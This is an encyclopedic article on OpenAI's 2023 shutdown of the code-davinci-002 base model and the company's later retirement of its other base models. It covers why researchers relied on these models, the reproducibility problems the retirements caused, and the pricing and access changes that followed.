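# OpenAI's retirement of code-davinci-002 and its later decisions on access to base models

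## What code-davinci-002 was and why researchers used it (2020 to early 2023)

code-davinci-002 was a large language model that OpenAI offered in 2022 and early 2023 through its API, the interface by which other people's programs send text to OpenAI's models. It was the largest model in the Codex series, which OpenAI promoted for writing computer code and which shares only a name with the company's later coding products. Many researchers used it for ordinary language instead. It was also a base model: its only training was to predict the next piece of text. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut the model down, then kept it for approved researchers after protests. The company later retired the other base models it sold, and it gave the base version of GPT-4 only to selected researchers.

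### Base models and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text; OpenAI's *Pricing* (2022) put 1,000 tokens at about 750 words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training minimizes

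−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over every position. Each term inside the sum is a log probability. To produce text, the software draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it and repeats.

A base model's output is whatever plausibly follows the input, which need not be helpful. OpenAI's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* illustrates this with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, a base model, continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a plausible continuation because the prompt could easily appear in a list of such requests. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, began explaining that people went to the moon. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, used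 the same example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) to distinguish predicting the next word from doing what the user wants.

The further training is called post-training. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer keeps the same objective but applies it to example answers, so that the model learns to predict a good response to an instruction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a step in which people compare pairs of outputs and the developer trains a second model to predict which output they would prefer. An algorithm, PPO in OpenAI's case, then adjusts the language model to favor outputs that score well.

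A base model can do useful work without any of this if the user writes the prompt so that the right answer is the most likely continuation. The user usually gives several solved problems followed by an unsolved one. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call the model's ability to use such examples in-context learning.

### The lineage, and how it became public

OpenAI's first GPT-3 models came in four sizes: ada, babbage, curie and davinci. By September 2022, davinci cost two cents per 1,000 tokens, fifty times the price of ada. The later models are harder to trace, partly because their names are misleading. The table combines descriptions from OpenAI's documentation with dates mostly from *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* (Fu, Peng and Khot, 2022), a widely cited attempt to reconstruct the models' history.

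| Model | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | 2020 | The original GPT-3 base models; davinci had 175 billion parameters |
| First Codex models | 2021 | Descendants of GPT-3 with training on public source code |
| code-davinci-002 | Between April and July 2022 | Base model of the GPT-3.5 series, with training on text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | May or June 2022 | code-davinci-002 plus supervised fine-tuning |
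| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | An improvement on text-davinci-002, with RLHF |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | March 2023 | An improvement on text-davinci-003 for chat |

Despite its name, code-davinci-002 was the model from which OpenAI developed the general-purpose text models and ChatGPT. Users could not have known this when text-davinci-002 came out. The name GPT-3.5 became public only with the "Model index for researchers", a documentation page that OpenAI put up in late 2022 and has since taken down. A Microsoft moderator quoted its key lines in reply to *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* (Machida, 2023), a question on a Microsoft help forum. According to those lines, OpenAI trained the series on "a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021", and code-davinci-002 "is a base model". Fu and colleagues thought it very likely that OpenAI had also tuned code-davinci-002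 on instructions, which would mean it was not a pure base model. The index does not support this, and only OpenAI could have known whether it was true.

The index also corrected the belief that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. People had assumed this because OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described RLHF and OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT for the models on its API. One of them was a researcher who writes as janus, whose 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported having blamed RLHF for the model's odd behavior in discussions with dozens of people over several months, without anyone objecting. A side note to OpenAI's January 2022 post had hinted at the difference, mentioning a "similar but slightly different" method for the API models.

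The index listed that method as FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that human labelers had scored 7 out of 7. Of the main text models, only text-davinci-003 had gone through reinforcement learning. But Leike said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models. If some of those had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their behavior by imitation.

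### Why researchers chose it

Price was a large part of why researchers used code-davinci-002. In *Codex Model Pricing*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user assumed that the model cost the same as text-davinci-003, two cents per 1,000 tokens, and learned that Codex was free while in beta. OpenAI limited the rate of requests, but an academic group could still run experiments that it could not have paid for.

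The Codex models also accepted long prompts, which matters when the prompt has to hold worked examples. At the 2021 launch, OpenAI gave a combined limit for prompt and output of 4,096 tokens for the larger model and 2,048 for the smaller one. code-davinci-002 later accepted about 8,000 tokens.

The model was good at learning from those examples. Fu and colleagues judged it probably the most capable GPT-3.5 model for natural language, ahead of the two text-davinci models derived from it. In their account, post-training made those models better at answering a bare instruction but worse at in-context learning, a tradeoff that OpenAI's researchers had called an "alignment tax". Code-davinci-002 was therefore the better tool for few-shot prompting. jkronand (2023), who was preparing a tutorial on prompting methods when the shutdown notice arrived, wrote that all the papers in that field over the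 previous year or so had used code-davinci-002. That is surely an exaggeration, but it suggests how widely researchers in the field used the model.

Finally, researchers used code-davinci-002 because it gave them access to log probabilities. OpenAI's Completions API, the older interface that continues a text, could return these with the output. Researchers could then measure the probability the model assigned to a given word, which a single sample of text does not show.

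### An example: forty solutions and a vote

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), for example, Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google tested two of the company's private models, LaMDA and PaLM. They said they also included two public Codex models, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002, to aid reproducibility.

Their starting point was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include the reasoning as well as the answer. The test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One problem concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the question is how much she earns. The procedure went like this:

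1. Put eight hand-written problems with worked solutions in the prompt, followed by the new problem.
2. Sample 40 solutions at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each draw; at zero the software always takes the likeliest token, which researchers call greedy decoding.
3. Extract the number after "The answer is" from each solution and discard the reasoning.
4. Return the most common number. In symbols, the result is the a that maximizes Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the answer in solution i and the indicator 1(·) counts one for each match.

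In the egg problem, 16 − 3 − 4 leaves 9, and 9 × $2 is $18. A solution that omits the 4 eggs used for baking gives $26, and one with a multiplication error gives some other number. The method relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer, even by different reasoning, while wrong solutions produce many different answers.

On GSM8K, code-davinci-002 solved 60.1% of the problems with greedy decoding and 78.0% with the vote. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM went from 56.5% to 74.4%, so a free public model was slightly ahead of Google's best private one. The earlier record that Wang and colleagues cite was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task, with a second large model to check its answers.

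They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the solution, which requires log probabilities. On PaLM, this made almost no difference once they corrected for length (74.1% with weighting, 74.4% without), because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

Free access mattered for work like this. Each score averages ten runs of 40 samples, or 400 solutions per problem, and the GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. At a guess of 100 tokens per solution, a single GSM8K score required about 53 million tokens, which would have cost a little over $1,000 at text-davinci-003's price.

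### Did training on code produce the reasoning?

The original GPT-3 was poor at chain-of-thought reasoning, but code-davinci-002 was good at it. Fu and colleagues conjectured in December 2022 that the ability was a side effect of training on code. They noted that text-davinci-001 had instruction tuning and still reasoned badly, which seemed to rule out instruction tuning as the cause, and that PaLM, whose training data was 5% code, could do chain-of-thought reasoning. They also found the link intuitive, because a program breaks a task into steps, as a solution to a problem does. They said these were correlations and that there was "no hard evidence" of a cause.

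One of Wang and colleagues' results fits poorly with the simple version of the conjecture. code-davinci-001 was also a Codex model, but it solved only 14.6% of GSM8K with greedy decoding, about 45 points below code-davinci-002. The presence of code alone therefore does not explain the gap between the two models.

Comparing finished commercial models cannot establish much more than this, because they differ in too many undisclosed ways. Later researchers trained models from scratch and varied the code in the training data. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that adding code improved natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2% relative to text alone. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found more mixed results with models of 374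 million parameters. More code improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks whose output has a formal structure, but reduced it on general knowledge and some purely linguistic tasks. Results from models that small are little guide to chain-of-thought reasoning, which tends to need larger models.

The most direct challenge comes from Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated pure code, with comments and explanations stripped out, from documents that mix code with prose. Then they replaced the pure code with other data and kept the mixed documents. The model trained with pure code did worse on mathematics than the model without it, by 14.38% on average and by much more on some hard benchmarks. There was almost no difference on GSM8K (+0.4%). They argue that the gains others had credited to code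 came from structured, step-by-step text, including text that mixes code with explanation.

This conflicts less with the earlier findings than it seems to, because Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup languages as code and also tested programming notebooks and question-and-answer threads, much of which Zhao and colleagues would put in the mixed category. Fine-tuning experiments offer some support as well. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewrote code examples in various ways before training on them. They found that pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code, and that disrupting the structure did more damage than disrupting the meaning. The mechanism remains poorly understood, as *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) notes. A narrower form of the 2022 conjecture, about structured reasoning text, now looks more plausible than the original.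 However, none of these experiments used OpenAI's data, so they cannot show what happened inside code-davinci-002.

### Mode collapse

Researchers also wanted base models so they could compare them with post-trained models and learn what post-training does. The effect that drew the most attention was mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow toward a few stock responses.

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus compared davinci with text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", davinci gave widely varied answers, while text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each successive token. For a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 heavily favored 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 did little to restore variety, and at 1.9 the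 text soon became nonsense. Methods like the forty-solution vote depend on varied samples, so this loss of variety could make them less effective.

The cause of mode collapse is less clear. The correction about FeedME had already shown that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model in the ordinary sense. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and that some RLHF models had more varied outputs than base models.

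The model index also showed that OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, not on davinci, so the two models janus compared differed in their original training as well as in post-training. At least one result suggests that this mattered. When the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 produced more evenly distributed random numbers than davinci, and code-davinci-002 did better than either. To isolate the effect of post-training on the GPT-3.5 models, researchers needed a GPT-3.5 base model, and code-davinci-002 was the only one OpenAI had released.

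## The March 2023 shutdown notice, the protest and the partial reversal

On Monday, March 20, 2023, OpenAI emailed its Codex users that it would stop supporting four models that Thursday: code-davinci-001, code-davinci-002 and the smaller code-cushman-001 and code-cushman-002. Users posted the email in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. In the email, OpenAI said that Codex had been a free limited beta since 2021. It explained that its newest GPT-3.5 models had become better at coding and that the change would free it to invest in "our latest and most capable models". It acknowledged that the change might be "temporarily inconvenient" and told users to switch to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a chat model that had been on the API for less than three weeks.

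*Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retired models, has the same two dates. It now shows GPT-4o as the replacement for all four models, but OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so users didn't get this advice at the time.

OpenAI's email discussed only writing code and did not mention research or the many people who used code-davinci-002 on ordinary language. jkronand, who was writing the tutorial on prompting methods, first told followers they had five days, then corrected this to three, and guessed that plenty of academics with half-finished papers had "just got an early deadline".

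### Why another model would not do

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the researchers' case that week in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. Their argument is that small changes in a model can have large effects on results, so checking a result requires the exact model that produced it. Suppose someone repeats the forty-solution vote on GPT-3.5-Turbo and scores far below the 78.0% that Wang and colleagues reported for code-davinci-002. Roughly,

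observed gap = effect of changing the model + error in the original result.

When a replication fails on a new model, the original paper might be wrong, or the new model might just behave differently. Rerunning the experiment on the original model tests whether the original result was right, apart from random variation between samples.

The argument applies mainly to failures. If the vote also helps on GPT-3.5-Turbo, that supports the method, arguably more than a second run on the same model would. Wang and colleagues had tested several models, so their general claim did not depend on code-davinci-002. Losing it did the most harm to claims about the model itself and to exact scores that researchers wanted to use as baselines in later papers.

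Researchers can also sometimes work out why a replication failed. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction*, a 2023 paper, is about getting models to write tests that reproduce reported software bugs. Its first experiments used code-davinci-002, which then became unavailable to the public. With ten attempts per bug, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 164 bugs and the June version only 72. Someone who had only the June model might have concluded that the original result was badly inflated. The researchers read the outputs and found that the June model was writing whole test files, which their software could not process because it expected single test methods.

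They could make that diagnosis because they had outputs to read, which is a reason to publish outputs. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (October 2022) had already warned that free access to Codex might not last, and its authors released their code and model outputs for that reason. Saved outputs let others check the scoring and look for mistakes, but not try a different prompt or draw a fresh sample. According to *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, Johnson and Obradovich could still offer their data and code for inspection, but nobody could rerun the prompts from their published study.

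Kapoor and Narayanan argued that moving to GPT-3.5-Turbo would not solve the problem for long, because OpenAI kept updating its newer models and maintained fixed versions, called snapshots, for only three months. This slightly understated OpenAI's policy, which was to keep a snapshot for at least three months after an updated version came out. OpenAI ended up keeping the March 2023 snapshot until September 2024, but researchers choosing a model in March 2023 could rely only on the three-month minimum.

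### How many papers were affected

Kapoor and Narayanan also tried to count the papers at risk. They searched the preprint server arXiv for computer science papers written after August 2021 with the word "Codex" in the abstract, and found 96. Their article uses this count to support both the statement that "about a hundred" papers had used Codex and the statement that "hundreds" would no longer be reproducible. The count does not directly support the larger figure and is only a rough guide to the smaller one.

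They acknowledged that it left out unfinished papers and papers published elsewhere. It also left out papers whose abstracts do not name the model. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper never mentions Codex, although code-davinci-002 produced some of its best results. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) does not mention it in its abstract either. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues were in the middle of their experiments for that paper when the shutdown notice came. They had 120 students at three institutions describe programming problems in plain English for a model to turn into code. Changing the model partway through would mean that some students had worked with a different system from the others, which is hard to correct for afterwards. They went on to advise against building research on proprietary models.

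The search could also overcount. A paper can mention Codex in its abstract without having used it, because it surveys the field or compares a new model with published Codex scores. Other papers used only the smaller or older Codex models. Kapoor and Narayanan did not report reading the 96 papers to exclude these cases. The number of papers that depended on code-davinci-002 was probably still higher than 96, since people who used it for ordinary language had little reason to put "Codex" in an abstract, but this is a guess.

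### Three days' notice

Developers objected to the timing at least as much as researchers did. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called the move "a major strategic misstep" that was shaking confidence in OpenAI as a platform just as competition was increasing. One forum user, who had been fine-tuning OpenAI's curie model for a project, wondered what would happen if the company withdrew that too and joined the waiting list for Claude, Anthropic's rival model. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that companies usually give months or even years of notice before retiring software.

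OpenAI spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick wrote in response that Codex had been "free and in a limited beta, with heavy rate limits" from the start, and was not one of the company's "actual widely available models", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023).

Nobody had paid for Codex through OpenAI's API, and its beta label was a warning that it might not last. But users also had some reason to expect that OpenAI would start charging for it rather than shut it down. When someone asked about the eventual price in the Codex FAQ on OpenAI's forum, the company replied that access was free "at the moment" and that it had no future pricing details to share yet. A research group could reasonably have read that as a sign that it would one day have to pay, and planned for it. The beta label also does not explain why OpenAI gave only three days' notice,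 and its email gave no reason for the date.

OpenAI's current rules might not have helped users of code-davinci-002 much. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months' for specialized variants, but the notice for models it labels as previews can be as short as two weeks. Code-davinci-002 was in a free limited beta, which looks more like a preview than either of the other two categories.

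### What GPT-3.5-Turbo could and could not replace

OpenAI had a decent case on coding. *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2023) compared code-davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on students' code from 150 help requests in an online programming course. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better in most respects, and found at least one real problem in 90% of the programs. But the task was to follow an instruction and explain something in prose, which post-training is meant to improve. The result is weak evidence about few-shot prompting, the use that had made code-davinci-002 popular with researchers. Hellas and colleagues also warned that the shutdown had made the Codex half of their study nearly impossible to replicate.

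The two models were a poor match for other uses. The table compares code-davinci-002 with three models that remained on sale. The token limits come from *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a blogger's copy of OpenAI's documentation from that June.

| Model | Token limit | Interface | Log probabilities, March 2023 | Base model | Price per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 8,001 | Completions | Yes | Yes | Free |
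| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4,096 | Chat Completions | No | No | $0.002 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4,097 | Completions | Yes | No | $0.02 |
| davinci | 2,049 | Completions | Yes | Yes | $0.02 |

A forum user whose prompts exceeded 5,000 tokens immediately noticed that they would not fit in GPT-3.5-Turbo. Researchers with long few-shot prompts had the same problem. GPT-4 accepted 8,192 tokens, but it was expensive and had a waiting list. By June, OpenAI was selling a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a limit of 16,384 tokens, so the problem lasted about three months.

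GPT-3.5-Turbo was available only through the newer Chat Completions API, which takes a list of messages between a user and an assistant, so developers could not update existing programs just by changing the model's name. *Codex CLI error* (ChadLevy, 2023) describes a user's attempt to do this on March 24 with a Microsoft tool that turned plain English into terminal commands. The user first got an error saying that code-davinci-002 did not exist, and after switching to GPT-3.5-Turbo, got another saying that a chat model would not work with this interface. Other programmers soon posted repaired versions, and one of them called the changes "small but non-obvious".

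Forum users disagreed about how much this mattered. One suggested presenting worked examples as earlier turns of the conversation, which works for many few-shot prompts. Another participant in *Who is still using Codex?* had rebuilt some simple code completions with little effort and thought the notice was too short but the anger excessive. Others missed insert mode, in which the model fills a gap between a given beginning and ending, because the chat interface had no equivalent. One user complained that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not be fine-tuned, but OpenAI had never offered fine-tuning for Codex either.

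The loss of log probabilities was bigger for some kinds of research and took longer to repair. In *Is `logprobs` being deprecated, or will it eventually be available*, a developer explained on OpenAI's forum that some applications use a language model to score existing text. The score is the sum of the log probabilities of the text's tokens, so a researcher can write two versions of a sentence and measure which one the model assigns a higher probability, without having it generate anything. The Completions API allowed this, but the Chat Completions API at first returned no log probabilities. OpenAI had added them by December 2023, when it published the guide *Using logprobs* (2023), but they covered only the tokens that the model itself had produced, plus up to five alternatives at each position. These help estimate how confident a model is in its answer, but they don't provide a general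 way to score text that a researcher supplies.

text-davinci-003 kept the old interface and the log probabilities, and someone replying in jkronand's thread thought it was probably a close substitute. It was not free, though, and it was a post-trained model. The only large base model left on sale was the original davinci, from 2020, with room for about a quarter as much text.

### "We didn't realize how much people liked this model"

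OpenAI changed course over March 21 and 22, before the shutdown took effect. Replying to another critic on Twitter, Kilpatrick said "we will continue to support Codex access via our Researcher Access Program" and linked to an application form. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model", and promised to keep supporting it for researchers, according to an update to The Decoder's story. His statement is easy to believe, because the email had presented Codex purely as a coding product. It also suggests that OpenAI had not asked many researchers before setting the date.

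Everyone else lost access on schedule. A user on the forum reported that OpenAI had cut off access, and by March 24 ordinary requests were failing. The model kept running after the official shutdown. OpenAI's status page entry *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute interruption on June 2, more than two months later. Some customers could also use the model through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which sold OpenAI's models separately. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who had set up code-davinci-002 there before July 6, 2023 could keep using it until July 5, 2024.

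Researchers had to fill in the form, and OpenAI decided whom to approve. Approved applicants got access "for a limited period of time", but OpenAI gave no end date. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this inadequate because OpenAI had not explained who counted as a researcher, how long a decision would take or how many people it would accept, and because developers outside research got no access.

Their objection follows from the purpose of replication, which is to let someone other than the original authors check the work, possibly years later and possibly without a university affiliation. Under these terms, that person needed OpenAI's approval and had to apply before an unknown deadline. Still, the program was a real concession because it let people with unfinished experiments complete them on the same model, which matters a great deal to a study like Nguyen and colleagues'.

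It was also more than the program offers now. In the current *Researcher Access Program application*, OpenAI invites researchers to apply for up to $1,000 in API credits. The credits expire after a year and apply only to publicly available models, so they could not have kept code-davinci-002 available.

### Whether academics should have relied on it

Some people had little sympathy. One reply to jkronand mocked the idea that nobody could have foreseen the closure of a "third party closed source API" and argued that academics should use open-source software. Another commenter accepted the scholarly concern about archiving, but thought researchers could also invest too much in the behavior of one model while the state of the art kept moving.

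Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with much of this. They recommended open models such as BLOOM, a large multilingual model that anyone could download, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a researcher already has. But for most of 2022 the open models were far behind on few-shot reasoning, so a group that refused to use code-davinci-002 would have been unable to study the abilities it was interested in, and might also have had trouble publishing. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Willison quotes the researcher Anna Rogers's proposal that reviewers should not be entitled to demand a comparison with any model that is not open and reasonably reproducible. Researchers could still use closed models under this rule, but they would have one less reason to feel obliged to.

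The choice also depends on what a paper is meant to establish. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) offers a framework for deciding when a closed model is acceptable, and argues that researchers often choose a model without examining or documenting the choice. A demonstration that some model can do a task can hold up better after the model becomes unavailable than a claim about why it can do the task.

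Most biomedical researchers have continued to accept the risk that a company will retire the model they use. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers and found that 77.7% were of commercial models available through an API, while 12.2% were of models with downloadable weights. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's confirmed retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. In 256 cases, the company had already retired the model by the time the paper came out.

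## The replacement of the GPT-3 base models and the retirement of their successors (July 2023 to October 2026)

On July 6, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire all four original GPT-3 base models on January 4, 2024. One of them was davinci, the only large base model left on public sale after the company withdrew code-davinci-002 in March. OpenAI would also retire the older post-trained models on the Completions API, such as text-davinci-003, on the same day.

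OpenAI's main reason was that customers had moved to the Chat Completions API, which was four months old and already accounted for 97% of GPT use on the API. OpenAI also wanted to make better use of its computing capacity. It argued that the chat format often gave better results and lowered the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. The company would keep the Completions API running, but it now called it "legacy" and planned no new public models for it. Researchers therefore had little prospect of buying access to a newer base model, such as the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave only to people it selected.

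The 97% figure measures traffic, so it is weak evidence of how many researchers still used base models. One busy commercial application can send more text than hundreds of research groups. The figure is better evidence for the argument about computing capacity, because a company has to keep hardware ready for every model it serves, including those that few people use. OpenAI did not say how much capacity it expected to gain.

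OpenAI replaced ada and babbage with babbage-002, and curie and davinci with davinci-002. Both replacements were also base models. The old prices below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the new ones from its documentation pages *davinci-002* and *babbage-002*.

| Retired model | Price per million tokens | Replacement | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | $0.40 | babbage-002 | $0.40 |
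| babbage | $0.50 | babbage-002 | $0.40 |
| curie | $2.00 | davinci-002 | $2.00 |
| davinci | $20.00 | davinci-002 | $2.00 |

The replacement cut the price for davinci users by 90%, but it hurt research by reducing the number of model sizes from four to two. Researchers need similar models at several sizes to study how an ability changes with scale, and two points are too few to show the shape of a trend.

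People who had fine-tuned the old models had to fine-tune one of the replacements or a chat model instead. OpenAI acknowledged that this would be difficult and promised them priority access to fine-tuning for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It offered to pay for customers to redo their embeddings (numerical representations of text, used mostly for search), but did not offer to pay for new fine-tuning.

### What OpenAI never disclosed about davinci-002

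In its documentation, OpenAI described davinci-002 as a model for natural language or code that was "not trained with instruction following", and advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead. It listed a limit of 16,384 output tokens and a knowledge cutoff of September 1, 2021. It did not state the model's parameter count, training data, benchmark scores, or relationship to davinci and code-davinci-002.

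The cutoff shows that davinci-002 was not simply the old davinci at a lower price, since Microsoft listed davinci's training data as ending in October 2019. The price suggests that the new model was much smaller or more efficient than the 175-billion-parameter original, but it is weak evidence about size because OpenAI could set prices however it liked.

Outsiders had managed to estimate the sizes of the original models. EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, ran them on standard benchmarks and compared the results with published scores for GPT-3 models of known size. One measure was perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

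exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

so a lower number means better prediction. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, curie had a perplexity of 4.00, exactly the same as the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. babbage was close to the 1.3-billion-parameter model (5.58 against 5.44), and ada was closest to the one with 350 million. The method needs a family of models with known sizes and scores, and OpenAI never published one for davinci-002.

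Measured comparisons of davinci and davinci-002 are scarce. The most direct is in an appendix to *Tell, don't show* (2023), a paper on how far factual statements in fine-tuning data shift a model's later predictions. The researchers repeated their experiment on gender and country with four fine-tuning runs of each model. In one version, the average effect was 0.69 (± 0.24) for davinci and 0.46 (± 0.39) for davinci-002. In another, it was 0.78 (± 0.27) for davinci and 0.35 (± 0.40) for davinci-002. The researchers concluded that the two models behaved in qualitatively similar ways.

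That is reasonable for the direction of the effect, although the second result for davinci-002 was not statistically significant. The effect was a third smaller in one version and less than half as large in the other, but with only four runs, the margins are too wide to tell whether the models really differed. These results would therefore have been of very little help to someone using davinci-002 to check a number from a davinci paper.

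OpenAI also listed GPT-3.5-Turbo as a possible replacement for fine-tuned versions of davinci. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) found that two fine-tuned snapshots of GPT-3.5-Turbo detected sarcasm less accurately than fine-tuned davinci. Their accuracies, 77.6% and 78.1%, were statistically no different from that of curie, which had cost a tenth as much as davinci. The researchers could say little about the cause because OpenAI had not disclosed the size or architecture of GPT-3.5 either.

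### What happened to old scripts on January 4, 2024

OpenAI planned to switch programs that used the four base models to the replacements automatically, so a program that used davinci would get davinci-002. Programs that used other retired models, such as text-davinci-003, would stop working until their developers changed the model name. OpenAI called the automatic switch an upgrade, and for most commercial applications it probably was one, since they would keep running even if their developers had missed the notice.

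For research, an error message would have been better than the redirect, which could hide the change of model. Suppose someone reran janus's random-number test in February 2024 with "davinci" still in the script. The redirect would return numbers from davinci-002, and the script would save them under davinci's name. If the numbers no longer favored 42, the person might blame chance, a bug or the original post.

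A replacement recommended by the provider can behave very differently from the original. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) gives an example from Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models. Groq's recommended replacement for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reversed 19 of 50 decisions to approve or decline a case (38%), and approvals fell from 23 to 6. Much of this may be ordinary variation between models, because two sizes of the replacement's own family disagreed with each other on 30% of the cases, but a researcher would still want to know about the switch.

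It is unclear whether the redirect worked as planned. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists January 4, 2024 as the shutdown date for the four base models and does not mention the redirect. Some of the other model names did stop working. On OpenAI's forum, the related topics under *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?* include a mid-January thread whose title is an error message that text-ada-001 "has been deprecated".

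The shutdown date came soon after some of the affected work was published. The November 2023 paper *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* tested seven GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The researchers left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo because neither could return probabilities. OpenAI had listed all seven models they tested for shutdown about two months later.

### The end of code-davinci-002

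code-davinci-002 was still running in June 2023, but OpenAI did not include it in the replacement table it published that July. In *Deprecations*, however, the model appears twice, first with the original shutdown date of March 23, 2023 and again among the base models that OpenAI retired on January 4, 2024.

The second entry lists gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement. OpenAI said this model was trained similarly to text-davinci-003, so it was post-trained. OpenAI suggested another base model for each of the five base models in that part of the list except code-davinci-002.

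OpenAI does not appear to have announced when approved researchers lost access. January 4, 2024 is the most likely date, and the continued research access would explain why the model is listed twice. But the first listed date did not end access for everyone, so the second might not have either. The second entry could also be a mistake. *Deprecations* later gave two shutdown dates for another model, gpt-4-1106-preview, and a participant in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, pointed out that the model was already gone by the earlier date.

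Microsoft originally planned to retire code-davinci-002 on Azure on July 5, 2024, but moved the date up to June 14. A Microsoft list of retired models confirms the June date. Some paying Azure customers could therefore use the model for almost 15 months after OpenAI ended public access, and possibly for longer than the researchers OpenAI had approved.

### The retirement of davinci-002 and babbage-002

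OpenAI released the two replacement models on August 22, 2023, according to endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks when companies stop supporting software. On August 29, 2024, OpenAI told developers that they could not start new fine-tuning on either model after October 28, and recommended GPT-4o mini, a chat model, for future work. Research groups that followed OpenAI's advice to rebuild their fine-tuned models on davinci-002 had about 14 months to train new versions. Microsoft retired both models on Azure in January 2025.

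Some researchers still valued davinci-002. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a comparison of human and machine writing in English and Czech, treated it as the most important base model in the collection. The researchers compared it to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the atmosphere, because developers may have trained newer base models such as Llama on text written by other language models. That would make the newer models less clean examples of a model before post-training. Another reason was that the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters could not produce usable Czech.

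The comparison with steel is plausible because the September 2021 cutoff came more than a year before ChatGPT, but the date is the only evidence for it. OpenAI never disclosed the training data, and GPT-3 had been producing text for the public since 2020, so davinci-002 may have been trained on a little machine-written text.

On September 26, 2025, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down both models on September 28, 2026. It cited declining use and said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. It suggested GPT-5 mini, and later also GPT-5.4 mini, as replacements, neither of which is a base model. The shutdown would end OpenAI's sale of base models to the public after six years.

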